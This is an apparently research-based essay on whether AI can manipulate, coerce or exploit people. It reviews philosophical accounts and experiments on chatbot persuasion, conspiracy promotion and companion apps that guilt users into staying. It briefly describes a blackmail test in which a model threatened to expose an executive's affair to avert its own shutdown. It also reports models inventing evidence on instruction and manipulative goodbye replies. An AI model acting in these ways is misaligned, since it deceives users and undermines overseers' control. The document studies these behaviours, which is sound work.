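Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave things as they are. Supporters of such policies often say that choosing a helpful default can't be manipulation, since a form must have some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival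 candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a default isn't innocent merely because the form had to have one. But the example doesn't show that the clinic's default is wrong, since Martin can cancel with a phone call, while the rival can't get back on the train.

### Leading someone away from an ideal

For Noggle, beliefs, desires and emotions can all go wrong. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator, in his view, tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unreasonable suspicions. The nurse does it to Martin by telling him that he is cleverer than her other patients when she has no idea whether he is.

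This account depends heavily on who sets the ideal. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own view of what the other person should believe or feel. On this version, if the clinic thinks men in Martin's position are too relaxed about their hearts, it isn't manipulating him when it frightens him a little, even if it has misjudged the risk. The father who opposed the New York trip sincerely thought his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty, so this version implies that he didn't manipulate her, which seems too generous to him.

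Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the father manipulates his daughter if her guilt was in fact out of proportion. But this standard also counts an honest adviser as a manipulator if he gets the facts wrong and frightens someone needlessly, which seems harsh.

Pressure is a further difficulty. A man who agrees to something because his wife has nagged him for a month may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions, only a sensible wish for some peace. *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises Noggle's account for failing to explain such tactics in the same way as trickery. According to Noggle's more recent theory, the subject of *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026), manipulators induce mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that pressure counts as manipulation because it gets people to act against their own better judgement.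 This explanation fits the recovering alcoholic very well but the nagged husband less well, because he might reasonably judge that giving in is best.

No version of the account helps much in judging the default. If Martin keeps an appointment because he forgot to cancel it, he has no false belief or misplaced emotion, unless he wrongly thinks a doctor chose him after looking at his records.

### Not caring about reasons

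Klenk proposes that someone manipulates if they want to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method will show the person any reasons for it. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls it indifference instead, because "careless" suggested laziness, when manipulators often plan very carefully.

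On this account, the clinic manipulated Martin if it tested several versions of the letter and sent the one that brought in the most men. If it chose "twice as likely" because it thought this was the clearest way to explain why his family history mattered, it explained the risk badly but didn't manipulate him. Similarly, his sister manipulates him if she would have used guilt whether or not it gave him a reason to go, but not if she thinks their mother's distress is a real reason and wants him to take it seriously.

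Klenk applies the same test to software, such as a meditation app that reminds its users to be mindful. The company manipulates users if it wants them to open the app more often and doesn't care why they do, but not if it chose the reminders because they help users see a reason to meditate. Two companies could therefore send identical reminders, and only one would be manipulating its users.

Under Klenk's account, a great deal of influence is manipulation. He accepts that this would include much ordinary selling, and parents getting small children to do things without explaining why, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He also allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, though the 2024 division keeps the two apart. Another awkward result is that a politician could manipulate voters with a sound argument. She would meet Klenk's conditions if she used it only because it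 polled well, and would have used a bad argument that polled better. The voters she convinced would still have been given good reasons, even though her cynicism is a reason not to trust her next speech.

None of the four accounts classifies every case well, perhaps because they don't all describe the same thing. Noggle and Klenk look mainly at what the influencer is trying to do, while Susser and colleagues also consider what the other person notices. El-Sayed and colleagues look at likely effects. They count an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely both to influence people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and to damage their control over a decision or its quality. They describe manipulation elsewhere as covert, but this definition doesn't require that, so it could include an open guilt trip. It could also exclude an honest default that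 people can easily change, since such a default does little harm to their decisions.

### Where deception fits

Robert Goodin, an early writer on political manipulation, thought that all manipulation was deceptive. Of the four influences on Martin, only the nurse clearly lies. His mother really will lie awake, the appointment is real and the statistic is correct.

People can deceive without lying, though. If the clinic wants Martin to think he is in great danger, and he does, it has given him a false belief by telling him something true. Klenk argues that hidden influence always involves deception in a broad sense, because people who hide their aims or methods mislead others about them. But even this broad sense doesn't cover the sister's guilt trip or the case of the man who openly tempts his rival to drink. It seems right to treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues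 do.

Some deception is harmless. Friends might get a woman to her own surprise party by telling her they are taking her to a quiet dinner. Calling them manipulators sounds strange, mainly because people usually use the word as a criticism. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. If he is right, we can say that the friends manipulated her without implying that they did anything wrong.

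### The fitness coach

Suppose the fitness coach in El-Sayed and colleagues' example tells a client that regular exercise will lower her risk of heart disease, then says she ought to be ashamed of her body. The client signs up for 20 sessions.

The coach's sentences are fairly easy to sort. The one about heart disease gives her a reason, and the one about shame presses on a weak spot. It is much harder to tell which one influenced her. She may have needed both, and even she may not know.

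The coach can also state a relevant fact about her health and humiliate her in the same sentence, as when he says, "You were out of breath after one flight of stairs." Klenk would ask why he said it, Noggle whether he thinks she should feel ashamed, and Susser and colleagues whether she understands what he is doing. Someone with only a transcript of the session couldn't answer any of these questions with confidence.

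Asking the client afterwards whether she noticed the coach trying to change her behaviour may not give a reliable answer. Carroll and colleagues, who discuss the same problem for AI systems, point out that people can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may encourage them to say yes. A researcher could learn more by having the coach give some clients only the evidence and others the evidence with the shaming, then comparing how many sign up. This would show the shaming's average effect, but not whether the shaming was what persuaded this client.

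## What has been measured of persuasion and manipulation by AI

Few experiments on AI separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of evidence. Most compare how much opinions changed among people who talked to a persuasive chatbot and people who didn't. They are therefore better evidence of how strongly AI influences people than of whether it does so by rational persuasion or by manipulation.

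### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In April 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues wrote that researchers had documented persuasion by AI. The systems they had in mind were, on average, no more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each participant to test the common fear that AI would soon tailor political messages to each reader. Its messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no detectable advantage over the others. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that AI-written messages shift opinions. Their three experiments had 4,829 participants and covered polarised issues such as a ban on assault weapons.

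*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants' ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. That could mean everyone shifted a little or some people shifted a lot.

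The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions, to see which changes made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
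| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same without having to get past any company's safeguards.

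Personalisation again mattered little, as none of the three methods Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than a point. However, Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile worked better than untailored ones. Findings on conversation also conflict. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas in the British experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. The British sample was unusually large, but the result may not hold for every issue or country.

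A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Chatbots instructed to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Chatbots that made more checkable claims were also generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This looks like good news, because rational persuasion works by giving people facts.

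Many of the AI models' claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system that could search the web, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

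The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims were also not associated with extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

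These experiments measured a mixture of rational persuasion and manipulation. A participant who heard ten true and relevant facts about a tax had reasons to change her mind. If four of the ten were false, she had been misled, and she had little chance to check them during the conversation. The system that picked the most persuasive reply did so without regard to whether the reply gave the user any reasons. On Klenk's account, it therefore manipulated people even when everything it wrote was true.

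### Elections and conspiracy theories

Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump. These chatbots, too, persuaded mainly by presenting facts and evidence.

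Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people are thought to hold on to them whatever the evidence. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that when Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. The effect hadn't faded two months later, and people who had talked to the chatbot about something else hardly changed their minds. This is probably the best example of rational persuasion by AI, since the chatbot answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since studied theories about events that are still developing (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026).

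The same ability can spread false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards produced similar results, so GPT-4o's safeguards seem to have made little difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

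Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It was still about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but when it was told to argue for them, the effect fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and omitting their context.

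This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the British finding that made-up information doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. The British chatbots mostly argued about ordinary policies, where there are plenty of true facts on both sides. Someone arguing that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals has far fewer true facts to use, so sticking to the truth weakens their case more.

In a final experiment, the researchers gave newer models permission to invent evidence, and the effect on belief depended heavily on the developer. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

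Research ethics required the researchers to correct the false beliefs immediately, so the experiments don't show how long those beliefs would have lasted. The corrections left people less convinced than they were at the start, and the participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. Outside an experiment, nobody would follow up with a correction. The experiments also lacked a control group that had no conversation. This is a minor weakness, because Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which people who had no conversation barely changed their beliefs.

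People were more careful about what they would share with others. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. When researchers told the chatbot to argue for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance. It fell by about 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite these instructions. The posts were mock-ups, but the result suggests that people may hesitate to repeat in public what a chatbot has partly convinced them of.

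### Against people who persuade for a living

A chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points might still be less persuasive than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in experiments with 6,923 people. Each person had a text conversation with either an AI or a human, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

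The human persuaders, except for the ordinary members of the public, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 87 best amateurs were selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
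|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of the amateur tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers coached debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't clearly improve their results. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human was from.

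The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more and faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore shrink in speech. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute says well over 200 words in 95 seconds, so typing may have held the debaters back more than a lack of arguments did.

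Again, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. If people can't tell, the accuracy of such conversations depends on whoever builds and instructs the chatbot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so AI persuasion isn't always less honest than human persuasion.

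The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who knew they were talking to an AI might be more sceptical, but studies in which researchers labelled messages as AI-generated haven't found that the label makes the messages less persuasive. Suspicion of bias may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

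In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change was temporary. The AI's remaining effect probably wasn't just people telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to repeat it months later.

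### Petitions and donations

A person's opinion can move from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale without any change in what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

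These effects are large, but they don't show that changing someone's mind leads to action. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy combined all the others and added 23.7 points.

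The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the cause, but most of the signatures they got were from people who already did. A supporter of nuclear disarmament doesn't need another argument against nuclear weapons, but she may need a push to sign something today. So we can't infer from experiments on opinions how much AI changes what people do. The effect could be larger or smaller than those experiments suggest.

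Some of these strategies are also closer to manipulation than listing facts is. One got people to plan how they would act, which seems harmless if they already want to. Others appealed to their emotions or had them imagine regretting it if they did nothing. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the chatbot tried to make them feel more regret than the cause deserved. The experiment can't settle this because it recorded how strongly people felt, but not what level of feeling the cause warranted.

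In one test from the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers added about 7p to the average donation and the AI about 21p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so its influence was closer to rational persuasion, if what it said was true.

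The requests in both experiments were small. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the £1 was money people had only just received. Getting someone to change their vote or give £20 a month may be much harder.

### Telling a model to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), reports the experiment most similar to the one with the fitness coach. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, included El-Sayed and built on the 2024 division. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

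A third of the participants read cards with arguments for one side. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over but had instructions not to deceive them. For the last third, the researchers told Gemini to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. The researchers separately measured how often Gemini used such tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

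In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had no such instructions. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or Gemini favoured, out of those who started on the other side.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
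|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and finance, Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did. Telling it to manipulate made no clear difference to how many people switched, though in finance the instruction made people somewhat more likely to strengthen a view they already held. So most of Gemini's advantage in these two areas came from something other than the listed tactics, perhaps from being able to answer questions.

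Health seems to be an exception, since telling Gemini to manipulate raised the figure from 41% to 55%. But the instruction may have worked partly by making Gemini more engaging. Participants also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it dull and repetitive. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear how often Gemini used them in the conversations about supplements.

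People changed their beliefs less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the media. This doesn't show that guilt is ineffective, because Gemini may have used it mostly on people who were already resisting.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the finance task, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative Gemini and 60% of those who had talked to the other version staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Neither version clearly increased donations to a political group or spending on supplements. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Most of the other experiments took place in one of those two countries, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

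The 8.8% figure is rough because the AI judge that counted the tactics matched human raters only 57% of the time on borderline cases, though it was right about 95% of the time on clear ones. The main results also come from a single session, so they don't show whether the changes lasted.

Even the better-behaved version of Gemini hid its goal in this experiment, so the results don't compare honest persuasion with manipulation. In the finance task, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so both versions might count as manipulative under their definition. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on the methods a system uses, which makes it easier to classify most of the replies without a listed tactic as non-manipulative.

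### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, and most earn more when people use them for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how these apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, hold a short conversation and then say goodbye, 200 times in each of six popular apps.

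In five of the six AI companion apps audited, 37.4% of replies to a user's goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some said they needed the user, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the behaviour is avoidable. The audit can't show whether the companies intended it.

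To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built and then say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion said "I exist solely for you, remember?" and begged them not to leave, people stayed for 42 seconds. They stayed longest, for 98 seconds, when it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing".

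The hook kept people talking after they said goodbye by making them curious, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to write back. Many people were just being polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, so second goodbyes took up part of the extra time. The comparison with friendly farewells also favours the hooks a little, because a farewell ends a conversation and any unfinished remark invites an answer. People would probably also have stayed for a friend who really had one more thing to say.

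In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and gave their opinion of the company. They rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. The clingy reply and the one that described grabbing the user's arm made them more inclined to give up the app, but the hook didn't. This gives companies a reason to prefer the hook, which works best and annoys people least. It also weakens the idea that customers will leave a company that manipulates them.

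The delays were short, and the participants had no real relationship with the companion. The experiments don't show what happens when a lonely person hears "please don't leave" every night for a year. The effect might wear off, or it might be much stronger with someone who has come to care about the companion. In an experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but ten extra minutes are far too few to show how a long relationship would change the effect.

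### Outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these people were paid to take part in surveys, and people who have agreed to discuss a policy for money are easier to reach than voters going about their day. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that getting people to have such conversations may be the main obstacle to mass persuasion, but they point out that participants in their 2025 experiments continued for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two without losing any pay. This shows that participants found the conversations interesting enough to continue, but not that they would have started them without pay.

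If a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot moves each of them by 12.9 points, the average opinion among all voters shifts by about a quarter of a point. If the effect fades as it did in the 2026 follow-up, less than a twentieth of a point is left several months later. A quarter of a point might still matter in the last week of a very close election. A campaign could also talk to the same people more than once, though nobody knows whether the effects would accumulate.

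Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. Getting people to start a conversation is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a campaign that texts strangers than for a company whose chatbot people already use. Such a company would already have an audience if it wanted to favour one side.

There is still little field evidence on persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, including a case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports show that AI is being used this way, but not how many votes it changed. To measure that, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its chatbot contacts and compare their turnout or opinions with those of voters it didn't contact.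 Researchers have tested canvassing and text messages this way for years, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't do the same with chatbots.

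## Whether an AI system can be the one who coerces or exploits

An experimenter can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions without asking whether the chatbot is the one influencing them. That question is harder to ignore for coercion, manipulation and exploitation, because their definitions also set conditions for the influencer. Nozick's coercer has an aim, a manipulator on many accounts has an intention, and an exploiter gains something. If an AI system can't have aims, intentions or gains, it can't coerce, manipulate or exploit anyone, and we have to look for a person who does.

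### No intention, no coercion or manipulation

The argument against coercion or manipulation by AI has two premises:

1. To coerce or manipulate people, one must intend to influence them.
2. AI systems don't have intentions.
3. Therefore, AI systems don't coerce or manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is consistent with people using AI to coerce or manipulate others. Susser and colleagues' definition of online manipulation, for example, refers to "another person's decision-making", which suggests that the manipulator is a person too. On this view, calling an algorithm manipulative is shorthand for describing what engineers or companies do.

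Cardiff University's short essay *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a case that doesn't fit the shorthand. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans of all political views videos that call for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so if anyone or anything manipulated the second group, it wasn't the engineer.

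Whether the argument works depends on what "intention" means. If it means a conscious wish, the second premise is plausible, but the first is too strong. A mother who sighs whenever her son mentions moving out may be manipulating him even if she sincerely believes she is just tired. The first premise is more plausible if an intention is a plan that guides behaviour, but then the second is doubtful. In Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, a model considered using the executive's affair before it did so. The argument seems convincing only if "intention" means different things in the two premises.

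### Acting as if it had an aim

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in the second sense, and stress that they make no claim about machines' minds or moral status. They test, roughly, whether a system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone covertly.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it gets in training. Suppose a program recommends articles and earns a point for each one a user finishes. It could earn more points later by making the user easier to please, for instance by turning a casual football fan into someone who will read anything about one club. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the program's choices through the user's tastes to later points, the program has an incentive to change those tastes. Training that rewards results over a long period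 gives it more opportunity to do so, because changing someone's tastes takes more than one article.

An incentive isn't enough, because the program may never discover the strategy. So Carroll and colleagues also ask whether we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under one proposal they discuss, a system intends an action if it takes that action when it could have done something else, and no alternative had a better expected result given its own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model, because we can't directly observe its goals or its model of the world.

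Another proposal is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes too. Suppose a companion app has learned to delay goodbyes with hints such as "one more thing". Its developer could retrain it with simulated users who hate such hints but stay when begged. If the app starts to beg, its replies depend on what keeps users there. If it keeps dropping hints, it may just have picked up the habit from dialogue in novels.

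The same approach works for coercion, except that a threat needn't be covert. Researchers could rerun the blackmail scenario with a different executive in charge of the shutdown. If the model left Johnson alone and threatened to reveal the new executive's secret, it would be acting as if it aimed to prevent the shutdown. It would also be choosing its threat to put pressure on the person who could stop the shutdown, which is close to what Nozick required.

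The test can identify systems that will keep influencing people until someone changes them. It may attribute aims too easily, since even a thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees. It also can't show that a system deserves blame, but Carroll and colleagues mainly want to detect and prevent harmful manipulation, and they insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

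Imitation is a bigger problem for the test for intent. A chatbot may learn guilt trips from its training text, as Carroll and colleagues recognise, and could repeat one without planning anything. It would then fail the test, but a user who cancelled her holiday out of guilt would have much the same complaint as if the chatbot had acted intentionally.

### Judging by the effect

One response, dropping intention and looking only at what happens to the target, counts too many cases as manipulation. In an example from Cardiff University's essay, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him.

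The essay's solution is to add a condition, which the longer paper "Manipulative Machines" develops. Something manipulates people if it tends to influence them by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why it is there. The stranger's face would look the same if it had no effect on Daniel, so it doesn't manipulate him. But the algorithm shows the extreme videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

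This account may still be too broad. If breeders favoured spaniels whose eyes they couldn't resist, the account implies that a spaniel's eyes manipulate anyone who gives the dog extra food because of them. Some people would accept this, since it doesn't mean the spaniel is to blame. We can likewise call an algorithm a manipulator without excusing anyone. The essay calls some algorithms manipulators and says that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing them.

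Looking at the effect also helps with some questions about coercion. Suppose a faulty chatbot tells the old man that it will send the story about the charity money to the whole town unless he signs over his house, and he signs. He should get his house back whether or not the chatbot had an aim, because he gave in to a credible threat and had no reasonable alternative. The chatbot's aim matters more when deciding whether there is a coercer to blame.

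### Exploitation that nobody intended

Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that exploitative acts need not be intentional, because exploitation is a form of injustice. On his theory, a buyer exploits a seller if an earlier injustice makes their deal better for him and worse for her than it would otherwise have been.

Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, illustrates this with a car auction. One bidder would pay up to $1,000 for the car and another up to $800. But the first bidder lost his wallet to a thief on his way in, so he has to drop out, and the second gets the car for $600. Without the theft, the seller would have received at least $810. The buyer doesn't know about the theft and the thief doesn't know about the auction, but on Steiner's theory the buyer has exploited the seller.

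If Steiner is right, exploitation doesn't require a mind that intends it. A bidding program that bought the car for $600 would affect the seller just as the man did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a plausible real example of unintended exploitation. American schools once had many highly qualified women teachers because discrimination kept women out of law and medicine. Society benefited from this, perhaps without anyone meaning to exploit the teachers.

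Ferguson raises two objections to Steiner's theory, the first of which is about responsibility. If exploitation is always wrong, someone should be responsible for it, but the buyer at the auction couldn't have known about the theft. Perhaps the thief is responsible through negligence, like a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian he never saw. But Ferguson changes the story so that the thief steals the wallet on a desert island, from a man who seems to be dying. A ship unexpectedly rescues them both, and the victim recovers and goes to the auction. The thief had no reason to expect that anyone else would suffer from the theft.

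Ferguson suggests that such exploitation is bad but not wrong, like a house fire started by lightning rather than by an arsonist. The buyer has done nothing wrong, but he may owe the seller compensation if he finds out about the theft. This seems a sensible way to treat software that charges a desperate mother $20 for an $8 medicine. Perhaps nobody at the pharmacy knew at first what the software was doing, but once she complains, they do know, and it would be wrong to keep her money.

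The second objection is that exploitation would be nearly everywhere. As Steven Walt pointed out, most property has a theft or other injustice in its history. Ferguson's dog-sitting for a neighbour in return for a bottle of wine might then count as exploitation, along with sweatshop labour.

To solve this problem, he required in 2013 that exploiters know what they are doing. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* describes his view in terms of criminal law, with the unfairness as the guilty act and the exploiter's state of mind as the guilty mind. The dog-sitter then no longer counts as an exploiter, but an AI system counts as one only if it has something like knowledge of people's bad position. An agent that records the date of the old man's surgery and times its offer accordingly might qualify, but pricing software that only predicts what people will pay probably wouldn't.

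### Who gains from an unfair bargain

A language model doesn't obviously gain anything from a cheap house. Closing a deal after training doesn't add to its reward, which is a number that a developer uses during training to adjust the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about social systems, which can make people vulnerable to exploitation without benefiting from it themselves.

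In *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, Ehring disputes the claim that wrongful exploitation requires an objective benefit to the exploiter. If he is right, we can't rule out that a model is an exploiter just because it doesn't benefit from a deal. But most philosophers require a benefit, so they would look for a person or company that benefits.

Suppose an AI agent finds out about the old man's surgery and buys his $300,000 house for $150,000. Its operator is $150,000 better off than after a fair sale. The developer of the underlying model might earn $5 in fees, and would have earned about the same from a fair deal. But if the operator hired the agent from a company that keeps 10% of whatever it saves him, that company earns $15,000, and it has a stake in the unfairness because it earns more when the old man gets less.

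Someone can gain from exploitation without being an exploiter. Malmqvist and Szigeti imagine an elderly man who underpays a migrant woman for housework and gives the savings to his adult son. If the son doesn't know where the money comes from, he is innocent. In another version, he keeps asking for money and tells his father to cut his costs, adding "I don't care how". He is to blame for contributing to the exploitation, but Malmqvist and Szigeti say he isn't an exploiter, because his father makes the deal and sets the wage. In a third version, the son lives with his father, suggests hiring the woman, interprets for them and enjoys the meals she cooks. This makes him an exploiter too, because he and his father are acting together.

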